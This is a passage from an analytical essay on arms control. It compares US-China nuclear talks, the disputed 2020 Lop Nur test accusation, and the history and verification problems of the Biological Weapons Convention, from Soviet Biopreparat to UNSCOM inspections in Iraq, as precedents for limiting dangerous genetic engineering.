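American and Chinese accounts of this expansion differ. DiNanno says China exploited the years when a treaty restrained the United States and Russia but not China. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) describes unofficial talks in July 2025 at which Chinese experts gave other reasons. They said people in China now considered the existing arsenal too small to deter an attack, and many of them worried about Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. Missile defences threaten a small arsenal more than a large one, because if an American first strike destroyed most of China's missiles,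 interceptors might stop the few that survived. The Americans at the meeting agreed that Golden Dome could be destabilising but doubted it would be ready before Trump leaves office.

Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, adds that Chinese leaders see American arms control proposals as attempts to contain them, and that they have noticed how the United States treats adversaries without nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese explanations can both be true, since being outside the treaties made China's nuclear expansion possible and fear of American power gave it a motive.

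China has long said it would not discuss nuclear limits until Washington and Moscow had made deep cuts. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Later that year the two presidents agreed, without a binding text, that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

China's refusal to join three-way talks softened on 19 November 2026, when Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen. The three agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's published statement left out his usual demand that the United States and Russia make cuts first. This may be a real change, but the joint statement contained no limits or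 plan for reaching them. The five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010, with no concrete results on disarmament.

Trump said that morning that the Chinese had offered to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000. If he described the offer accurately, Beijing is willing to limit its arsenal in exchange for a large American cut. The American stockpile would fall from about 3,700 to 1,700, which would still be almost three times as large as China's.

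### The accusation of a secret test

The day after New START expired, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the test ban. China's foreign ministry called the claim "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, which Trump had announced in October 2025. Two weeks later, a ministry spokeswoman dismissed the accusation as "shadow chasing", according to TRT World's *China urges US to honour nuclear test moratorium* (2026).

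The public evidence does not settle the matter. The test ban organisation's monitoring stations recorded two tiny tremors that day, 12 seconds apart. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and that these tremors were far too small for anyone to establish their cause from its data alone. China's ambassador in Vienna cited an earlier statement by Floyd in China's defence (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), but the network's data cannot rule out an explosion that small.

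NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the area around Lop Nur, China's old test site. The signal had features consistent with an explosion, but earthquakes can produce the same pattern, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM, noted in mid-February that no other government had confirmed the accusation.

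DiNanno said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. In a study cited by Liang, the US National Academies found that this could make an explosion in rock look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-ton test would then resemble one of about 8 to 15 tons, well below what the monitoring network can reliably identify. But the Academies also warned that a tester could not be sure how well the cavity would work.

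China and the United States have argued all year about what happened at Lop Nur, and inspectors might learn more by visiting the site. The test ban treaty provides for such visits, but only once it has entered into force. That cannot happen until both countries ratify it, and neither has done so.

American officials have since used the dispute against the treaty. In October 2026 the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). US and Chinese officials have also privately discussed the accusation. CNN reported that the Americans had considered mutual visits to test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories, though senior Chinese officials denied making the proposal.

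This dispute suggests that limits on biology would be hard to police, because a forbidden experiment on a virus would produce no signal outside the laboratory. Nuclear explosions shake the ground, and seismologists have studied them for decades, yet the two governments still argued over the faint signal from a small one.

### Which conditions hold today

Rivals have accepted limits most readily when neither would be left far behind. The Soviet Union signed SALT I after it had roughly caught up, and Japan accepted a naval ratio of five to three in America's favor while its leaders thought that was a good deal. The United States now has about six nuclear warheads for every Chinese one, and Beijing has little reason to make that ratio permanent. The Arms Control Association suggests that the five main nuclear powers freeze their forces at current levels, which would restrict China more than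 the others.

Biotechnology looks better in this respect. Each country leads on some measures, so neither would clearly be accepting second place by agreeing to limits, even if both worry about falling behind.

Past negotiators also limited things they could count, such as battleships and missile silos, which are large and hard to move. Counting reveals little about a biological experiment, because the crucial facts are what the scientists are making and why. Rivals also tend to shift their efforts to whatever an agreement leaves out, as they did with cruisers and multiple warheads. If Washington and Beijing banned certain experiments on a list of viruses, each would worry about the other's work on unlisted viruses.

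Arms limits work better when a cheat cannot gain much before the other side responds. DiNanno quotes the strategist Fred Iklé, who argued in 1961 that what matters after a violation is "the political and military consequences", because these decide whether the violator gains. Cheating is therefore less dangerous under a high limit than under a ban. A country that hid 100 extra warheads while New START was in force would have exceeded its limit by about 6%, and its rival would still have had plenty of warheads to retaliate with. If both countries had given up nuclear weapons entirely, the same 100 warheads would have given the cheat a monopoly.

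Most proposals on genetic engineering are bans, so how much a country could gain by cheating is especially important. In this respect, a ban on mirror life compares well with past agreements because a country that cheated would gain very little, while a ban on enhancing viruses compares badly because it might gain a weapon.

Countries outside an agreement can also undermine it. The INF Treaty and New START lost support in Washington partly because China was free to build what they restricted. A deal between the United States and China would have the same problem if scientists elsewhere could do the forbidden work. This is less of a worry for mirror life than for embryo editing or enhanced viruses, because mirror life would be expensive to create.

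Finally, the superpowers were able to keep arms control separate from their other disputes. Soviet leaders received Nixon in Moscow to sign SALT I in May 1972, weeks after he ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbour, where Soviet ships delivered supplies. China has been less willing to separate the two, and Feng calls its habit of linking unrelated issues a classic diplomatic tactic. A $14 billion arms package for Taiwan was still awaiting Trump's approval in November 2026, so the dialogue announced in Shenzhen could end the way the last one did.

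The United States has also become a less reliable partner. Kühn and Williams argue that partisanship in Congress has made it much harder for a president to conclude formal agreements and keep them. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, while announcements like those of 1991 need only the two leaders. Parallel restraint is therefore easier for Washington, and Beijing would not have to sign the kind of bilateral limit it has always avoided. But if neither side arranges a way to check the other's compliance, the result can be a dispute like the one over Russia's short-range weapons.

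## What happened to the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the closest precedent for limits on dangerous genetic engineering. Like the nuclear withdrawals of 1991, it began with a president's announcement. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War and had several ready for use.

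### Why Nixon gave them up

Nixon explained his military reasons publicly, saying in a statement that Patrick and Barton quote that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A commander who spreads a disease can't be sure whom it will infect, and enemy soldiers may go on fighting for days before they fall ill. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so it didn't need to be able to retaliate with biological weapons.

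Some of the administration's advisers worried more about other countries acquiring biological weapons. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that few governments could build them, which suited the United States, but biological weapons would probably be much cheaper. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued that the United States would be foolish to perfect a weapon that poorer countries could then copy.

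These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because a useless weapon would pose little threat if it spread. American field trials in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could cause casualties over large areas. Nixon gave up a weapon that probably worked but that the United States, with its large nuclear arsenal, could do without. In the payoff model, G was small for the United States and the shared danger was large, so restraint made sense whatever the Soviet Union did.

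### What the Soviet Union did after signing

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. In between, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines while developing weapons. Ken Alibek, its deputy head before he moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Estimates for the whole Soviet programme, including military and agricultural laboratories, reach about 60,000.

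Scientists helped start this expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, warned the leadership that the country was falling behind in genetic engineering, which Western biologists had just begun to develop. Weapons work brought in the money to catch up. The Soviet Union therefore began pursuing genetic engineering for military use shortly after the United States had given up its biological weapons program.

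Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had given up biological weapons. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. As in the trust dilemma, that belief gave them a reason to race, and without inspections Moscow had little chance of discovering its mistake. But suspicion alone doesn't explain why the Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, more than a government would probably have needed just to insure against American cheating.

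The programme endangered Soviet citizens first. In 1971 smallpox escaped from a weapons site near the Kazakh town of Aralsk and killed three people, according to Patrick and Barton. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. Patrick and Barton put the death toll at 70, while Meselson, who led a team that interviewed victims' families in the early 1990s, identified at least 66 deaths.

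Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident and said so in 1980, but outsiders could not investigate, and Meselson at first found the Soviet account plausible. His team settled the matter only after the Soviet Union collapsed, by showing that most victims had lived or worked directly downwind of the military site. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak stayed in Sverdlovsk, but an enhanced virus might have spread further.

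In January 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, according to the US State Department (2025). The accusation had few consequences. The two countries signed the INF Treaty on missiles less than four years later, and the United States did not restart its own biological weapons programme.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet effort from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the organisation to British intelligence. The British and American governments then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, confirmed that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered an end to it.

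### Visits that stopped at the military gates

By then the three governments had begun to visit one another's laboratories. American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a Soviet team that included Alibek visited American sites that December. Alibek wrote that he saw no sign of an American weapons programme, and that his superiors then wanted a report saying there was one.

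In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a larger set of visits. The visits would start with non-military sites, which each side could see at short notice, and then move on to military ones. The Americans and British went to more Russian laboratories, and Russians visited sites in the United States and Britain, including some owned by drug companies.

The visits ended in 1994 because the governments could not agree on terms for the military sites. Russia would not open its own without equivalent access to American and British ones, which was a reasonable request for a great power to make. But the Americans and British saw the visits as a way to make Russia, which had admitted breaking the ban, prove that it had stopped. They were reluctant to let it cast suspicion on their own defence laboratories and companies.

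No outsider has inspected Russia's military laboratories since. The State Department believes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and runs an offensive one today. It points to expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons, and to Russian laws that make it a crime to disclose anything about the Soviet programme. Russia denies the accusation. Secrecy and building work would also fit a defensive programme, and the department has classified some of its information, so outsiders cannot judge how strong its case is.

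### The attempt to add inspectors

The Soviet violation persuaded many governments that the BWC needed a verification system. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text of about 200 pages.

Under this draft, each country would have declared its biodefence programmes, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine factories and certain other sites. A new international organisation would have sent small teams to randomly chosen sites among these. It could also have asked governments to explain doubtful declarations and, if enough members agreed, investigated suspected violations. During visits, the host country would have had a lot of control over what the visitors saw.

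On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said more redrafting would not help. The United States thought inspectors would fail to catch a determined cheat, because weapons work looks so much like ordinary biology. It also feared the inspectors would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Supporters of the protocol answered that a cheat would at least have to maintain a cover story in front of trained inspectors, which is harder than keeping quiet.

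The American worry about biodefence was real. That September The New York Times revealed secret projects in which US agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could have produced biological agents. Officials said the projects were defensive, but if inspectors had found the same things in Russia, they probably would not have accepted that explanation.

Neither Russia nor China had embraced the draft. Russia wanted the protocol to define its terms and set threshold quantities for dangerous agents, which Western governments thought would open loopholes in a ban that depends on what the agents are for. China was wary of routine visits and, along with several developing countries, wanted relief from Western export controls. Because the United States rejected the draft first, Russia and China never had to decide whether to let inspectors in. China has since been able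 to call for verification with little risk that others will agree to it.

### What Washington and Beijing accuse each other of

The US State Department says that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, but it is more cautious about China. It believes China had such a programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production in Beijing and Lingbao, and says China reportedly made weapons from anthrax, plague and several other agents. China joined the BWC in 1984, so if those dates are right, it broke the treaty for some years. Every year since 1989, China has filed the declarations that members exchange, and it has never mentioned an offensive programme in them.

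The department's concern about the present is narrower. It says that in 2024 Chinese military medical institutions did research on toxins and biotechnology that could have uses in weapons. Chinese institutions have also studied toxins from marine life, which do not appear in China's declarations. The department says this "raises concern" about compliance, which is a weaker charge than alleging a violation. In its chapter on China, it does not allege that Beijing is engineering viruses for war, though it says China can probably use public AI tools for work relevant to biological weapons.

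Some Americans consider this too mild. DiNanno and Paula DeSutter, who had both been State Department arms control officials, accused the Biden administration of leaving secret Chinese virus research out of its 2021 compliance report, according to The Washington Times (2022). The April 2025 edition, published before DiNanno took his present post, does not mention such research either.

American and Chinese officials used to discuss these suspicions directly. They arranged a video meeting in 2020, but the Chinese side cited technical problems and did not appear, according to The Washington Times (2021), which cited that year's compliance report. It was the first time in four years that China had refused such a meeting. The 2025 report lists no direct talks with China on the subject, only an American statement at a chemical weapons conference.

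China says it has always complied with the convention, and it makes its own accusations against the United States. In March 2022 Zhao Lijian, then a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries. Chinese state media repeated Russian claims that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine had done covert weapons research, which the United States and Ukraine denied. Ukraine owned the laboratories, and the American money came from a programme to secure dangerous pathogens left over from Soviet times and to track outbreaks.

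In November 2022, Russia used the BWC's complaint procedure to ask the UN Security Council for a commission to investigate its claims. China was the only other country to vote in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Even if more countries had voted for the investigation, the United States, which Russia was accusing, could have vetoed it.

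American claims about China's past name sites, dates and agents, which makes them more specific than China's claims about Ukraine. But the State Department has published little of the evidence behind them, and neither government has offered the other a way to check. In a November 2025 white paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused "this certain country", evidently the United States, of undermining arms control by withdrawing from agreements. Each government can use the other's record as a reason not to trust a new promise.

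### The AI verification proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Trump seemed to abandon the American position on verification. He told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel doubted that AI alone could fill the gap in verification, but urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and offer Trump a role for American AI in the convention before he lost interest.

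The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on a disarmament blog, was more sceptical. Trump had spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons, and the government released no plan. According to rumour in Geneva, where the BWC's members meet, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had pressed for the passage late in the drafting, which might explain why Trump linked the subject to "reckless experiments" and the COVID-19 pandemic. A month after the speech, the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted to develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for implementation, enforcement and verification, in place of the single system.

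DiNanno went to Geneva that December to explain. American officials held a lunchtime event for the BWC's members, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), and the flyer listed "What exactly is AI?" as a topic. DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification near the end of his speech but didn't connect it to AI. According to The Trench, the officials sidestepped questions about how anyone could make AI reliable enough for verification.

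Richard Guthrie, who reports from Geneva for a network of non-governmental groups, took a more favorable view in CBW Events (2025). He thought DiNanno's presence showed how much political attention the subject was getting. Officials of DiNanno's rank seldom attend BWC meetings.

Most of what DiNanno described would usefully make honest governments more transparent, but it would do less to detect a military laboratory that publishes nothing and leaves its real work out of its declarations. The National Defense University's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* calls the plan promising but warns that someone could modify the same algorithms to deceive the system. The hardest part is making a system that, in Trump's phrase, "everyone can trust." If an American company built it, Chinese officials would have to rely on American software to judge Chinese laboratories.

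### A treaty meeting in its last week

The members of the BWC have been trying to strengthen it by another route. In 2022 they created a Working Group to consider seven subjects, including verification, transparency and scientific advances. It decides by consensus, so any of the 189 members can block a decision. The group missed its deadline in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was supposed to act on its report. Members scheduled three more weeks of talks in 2026, the last from 7 to 11 December.

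The draft report would create two permanent bodies, one to advise on science and one to help members cooperate on peaceful biology. For verification, it would only set up another working group, open to all members, to develop ways of checking compliance that might or might not be legally binding. Even if the talks in Geneva succeeded completely, members would be restarting the negotiation on verification that ended in 2001.

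Members came close to agreement in August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that they had settled 93.5% of the text, at least informally. Guthrie says Iran and Russia were the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. But the 93.5% figure overstates the progress, because members can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails, and the remaining disputes are old ones. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) points to the dispute over exports, in which some countries want easier access to materials and expertise while others insist on their right to refuse.

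The United States also delayed progress. Less than a year after Trump's speech, it questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. It also opposed letting a fund for scientific cooperation accept money from donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union.

American and Chinese diplomats even disagreed about the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of responsible conduct for scientists that began at a Chinese university and obliges neither government to do anything. The United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them. An earlier draft had members "endorse" the guidelines, and China said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". If the two governments cannot easily agree on how to refer to a voluntary code, they will take a long time to agree on a definition of dangerous research.

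Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he remained optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The next review conferences are due in 2027 and 2032. Some delegates have privately begun to wonder whether a different forum would serve them better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol covers only use, so it would give governments a basis for investigating attacks but not laboratories.

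### Adding to the treaty from outside

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), doubts that a forum with so many members could agree on anything new. He wrote in August 2026, soon after American researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. Lewis considers two ways to supplement the BWC.

In one, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia would promise not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons. They could do this without a treaty, but Lewis thinks it unlikely because China and Russia are preoccupied and the Trump administration prefers to talk about trade. The promise would add little legally, since the BWC already forbids biological weapons however they are designed. Its value would be political, because three presidents would be publicly repeating an old commitment when each of their governments suspects another of breaking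 it.

In the other, governments would agree on technical thresholds, as they did for missile exports, where the rules depend on a missile's range and payload. Lewis says that nobody yet understands AI well enough to set thresholds that would last. He also recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China tended to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own. Thresholds have a further drawback in biology. When Russia asked for them in the 1990s, Western negotiators saw that a laboratory could work just below the limit and claim to be within the law.

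Lewis concludes that calls for a new agreement are premature and that governments should amend existing ones. The talks in Geneva show how slow amending them would be. His account of the politics is slightly out of date, since Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI the following month. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* had urged the two presidents to start work on AI and biological weapons when they met, and the new dialogue could include that work.

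### Whether the ban failed

People who think the ban failed can point to the Soviet Union, a founding member of the treaty, which built the largest biological weapons programme in history while the treaty was in force. It took a defector to reveal its scale. The Soviet Union suffered no serious penalty and went on signing arms agreements with the United States, which had accused it of violating the ban. South Africa, another member, also ran a secret programme. If the State Department is right about Russia, the Soviet violation has continued there since the Soviet Union collapsed.

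Guthrie looks instead at the countries that have stayed out, arguing that biological weapons have not spread the way many people feared and that the BWC deserves much of the credit. The State Department accuses two of the treaty's 189 members of having offensive programmes today and raises concerns about two more, China and Iran. Nuclear powers display their missiles in parades, but biological weapons are shameful enough that no government defends their use or admits to having them, and violators lie about their programmes.

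That list of four may be incomplete, because American intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet programme for years and could be missing others. It is also hard to separate the effect of the treaty from the drawbacks of the weapons. Lewis says that they are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, so many governments might have left them alone anyway. He overstates this when he writes that nobody has used one except "in a salad bar and a subway car". Japan used them in China in the 1930s and 1940s, anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001, and the weapon in the Tokyo subway was a nerve gas, which is a chemical weapon. Still, biological attacks are rare, probably more because of the weapons' drawbacks than because of the BWC. Chemical weapons are banned by a much stronger treaty, with inspectors, and Syria used them repeatedly after joining it.

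The treaty may have done more to prevent weapons programmes than attacks. A middling power that considered developing biological weapons in the 1980s would have had to hide the work, lie to its allies and risk exposure, for a weapon it could never openly threaten to use. A government with few scientists to spare might well have decided against it. This is hard to prove because governments rarely disclose decisions not to build a weapon.

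The ban's success with smaller countries gives little reason to expect similar success with the United States and China. Both are much more like the Soviet Union than a middling power, with large scientific establishments, secret military laboratories and vetoes in the Security Council. The history of the BWC suggests that such a state can cheat for many years if its leaders want to, and that shame will make it hide the work rather than stop.

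It also suggests that a country may gain very little by cheating. The Soviet Union spent heavily on weapons that it never used in war, and it couldn't deter anyone with an arsenal that it denied having. The only people the programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. The United States complied with the ban throughout and suffered no identifiable loss. The pessimists are right that a rival may break a ban on biology, but in this case the violation did not put the United States at the Soviet Union's mercy.

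The outcome depended on two things: biological weapons were hard to control, and the American nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons now, so each could reason as Nixon did. Patrick and Barton warn that his calculation may no longer hold, because AI and gene editing could let governments design diseases that are more virulent and more precisely targeted. A virus that spared its makers would be much more useful to an army than anthrax was, and a secret programme to build one would be more tempting than Biopreparat. Mirror bacteria, by contrast, would threaten the crops and forests of whoever released them, so Nixon's description fits them even better than it fitted the weapons he gave up.

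## Whether compliance could be checked

A government that agreed to new limits on biology would want to know that its rival was not building a secret weapons program like the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, but inspectors would struggle to confirm this. A virus laboratory needs far less space than a uranium enrichment plant, and hospitals and universities own most of the same equipment. Scientists can also destroy a culture and later regrow it from a small sample, which makes it much easier to hide than a missile silo.

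Many of the machines also have innocent uses. Lewis, writing for CEPA, recalls that people who wanted to restrict biological weapons once considered limits on breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce germs. No treaty could presume that every brewery was making weapons, so inspectors would have to determine how people intended to use ordinary machines.

### What else an inspector would see

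Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons because inspectors would see more than whether they were complying. For example, someone who searches a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state that is keeping its word can prove it by letting the other side inspect.

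One model of arms control describes a deal between a state that might arm and a state that monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. For example, if deterring cheating takes a 60% chance of detection, but any inspections giving more than a 40% chance would expose too many secrets, no inspections can satisfy both states. If spies and satellites already provide the 60% chance, the deal can work without inspectors.

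In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspectors can learn whether a state is complying and nothing else, however tempting it is to cheat. This is more hopeful than the simple payoff model, in which nothing deters a state from cheating if it would keep enough of a head start. The results differ because Coe and Vaynman let the watching state reward compliance with concessions on other disputes, and Washington and Beijing have many such concessions to trade.

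The historical evidence shows officials repeatedly worrying that inspections would expose secrets. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of armies and air forces partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide anything but would also expose more American secrets. Thirty years later, American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then realised that they could not accept them on American soil. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one factory, the Americans planned to use a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

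Officials can also use secrecy as an excuse to resist inspections. By the late 1980s Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so the risk of allowing them looked small enough to accept. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

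Both countries have a lot to hide in biology. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do more harm to a state that controls its press and whose armed forces own the relevant sites, which describes China better than the United States. But American drug companies and biodefence laboratories also have valuable secrets, and the United States cited the risk to them when it rejected the BWC protocol in 2001. An international inspectorate that disclosed only whether each country was complying would reduce the problem, provided both countries trusted its staff to keep everything else secret.

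### Two tests for dual-use technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and industry use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, close inspection exposes much more than they need to see to check compliance.

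They applied these tests to 24 military technologies. Long-range missiles have been among the easiest to limit since about 1970. In 1964, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for warheads and for space flight. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos and space rockets on large open launch pads, so analysts could tell them apart in photographs.

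Nuclear technology is harder to classify as civilian or military, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so a government can admit inspectors without exposing the rest of its armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they raised no broader security concerns.

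Biotechnology has failed both tests since 1953, when scientists worked out the structure of DNA. Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone", along with drones and cyber weapons, and they expect AI to end up there too. The only agreement they found there is the BWC, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems.

They treat biotechnology as a single case, however, and the four activities that worry people give different results.

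| Activity | Could outsiders tell forbidden work from permitted work? | What else would they see? |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen enhancement | Rarely, because vaccine research and weapons work can involve the same experiment | Biodefence plans and drug companies' research |
| Mirror life | Yes for a finished organism, but not for many of the early steps | Little today, but more if mirror drugs become a large industry |
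| Heritable editing | Yes if they knew which embryos a clinic had used to start a pregnancy | Few military secrets, but private medical records |
| Gene drives | Yes after a release, but not easily in a laboratory | Little, because few laboratories do the work |

Only pathogen enhancement clearly belongs in the dead zone. Heritable editing fits the tests awkwardly, because people object to it for reasons unrelated to weapons. A clinic that edits embryos for research uses the same techniques as one that intends a pregnancy, so inspectors would have to read patient records to tell them apart. Patients would reasonably object to a foreign government reading their records. National regulators could inspect the clinics instead, but each country would then have to trust the other's regulator.

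For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do rather than what they possess, since others can see the effects of actions. They accept that this means responding only after the damage is done. That would be too late for an escaped virus, and possibly for a gene drive that had begun to spread.

The United States and China would agree sooner on a rule about conduct inside laboratories, such as one that allows scientists to enhance viruses only at declared sites with the strictest containment. Inspectors could then treat any such work elsewhere as a violation, whatever the scientists intended. The rule would make accidents less likely but would not stop a declared laboratory from working on weapons.

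### What inspectors found in Iraq

The BWC still has no inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The best evidence on how inspections work comes from Iraq. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission called UNSCOM to find and eliminate Iraq's biological weapons, chemical weapons and longer-range missiles.

UNSCOM's inspectors could visit any site without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could copy documents, question staff, take samples and install cameras, and the United States lent them a U-2 spy plane. Iraq accepted these terms only under an implicit threat of renewed war. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996) describes these terms as the most intrusive in history. Tucker, who served as an inspector, thought no negotiated treaty could go as far.

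Even so, the inspectors missed a great deal. Iraq first denied having had any biological weapons programme, then admitted only to defensive research by ten people. UNSCOM eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. According to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, inspectors had suspicions but learned little about the programme's size or nature in over four years. Iraq had built a factory called Al Hakam to make biological weapons, but CBW Events describes a report from this period which concluded that nobody could make them there because the factory lacked proper containment.

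Yang (2014), in *Biological Inspections in Iraq*, warns that inspectors used to strict safety precautions may wrongly assume that nobody would make weapons without them. People do if they know no better or have no choice. Yang Ruifu, a scientist at China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, joined an UNSCOM team in 1998 and met a senior Iraqi scientist who was handling bacteria without gloves or a mask.

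Purchase records exposed Iraq's biological weapons program. In late 1994 UNSCOM compared the amount of growth media (nutrients for growing bacteria) that Iraq had bought with the amount Iraq could account for. Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988 and said it was for hospital tests. But by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so it had bought almost two centuries' supply of a product that keeps for about five years. These figures come from UN reports collected in FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*.

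UNSCOM confronted Iraq in February 1995, and on 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, though it denied putting them into weapons. On 8 August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Nine days later Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and admitted to having biological weapons, as well as more agents and sites.

Coe and Vaynman credit this "chance defection". The dates in *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, from the British public investigation known as the Iraq Inquiry, suggest that the inspectors also deserve a good share of the credit, since they had extracted the first admission five weeks earlier. But the inspectors alone had not got Iraq to admit to the weapons themselves.

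UNSCOM then monitored Iraq's ordinary biological work. By 1998 it was watching 91 sites, had tagged 1,335 pieces of equipment, and had a resident team of 11 biological inspectors. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who launched this system, considers surprise visits by knowledgeable inspectors its most powerful tool, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. Nobody has found evidence of forbidden biological work in Iraq during those years. The monitoring may have deterred such work, but Iraq may also have held back in the hope of getting sanctions lifted.

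Iraq's disarmament did not reassure the United States. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons and the related records on its own, so experts who met in 1998 could not verify its account. Saddam also obstructed inspectors' visits to his palaces and his security service. Coe and Vaynman argue that he did this to protect his life, because the service that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA had placed people in inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, but Iraq no longer had the weapons when the United States invaded in 2003.

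For years UNSCOM could not prove that Iraq had a biological weapons programme, and long after the programme ended, the outside world still refused to believe it was gone. Both problems would be worse with the United States and China, which have far more biological work to monitor than Iraq did. Neither would let foreign inspectors enter any building they chose. Both countries also make many of their own supplies, while Iraq had bought its growth media abroad.

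### Why most alarms would be false

Yang also describes inspectors opening freezers in Iraq and finding some vials with the wrong catalogue number or no paperwork. Inspectors without laboratory experience tended to find this suspicious, while those with it knew that every laboratory makes clerical errors. Innocent mistakes like these would cause most of the alarms in a large country.

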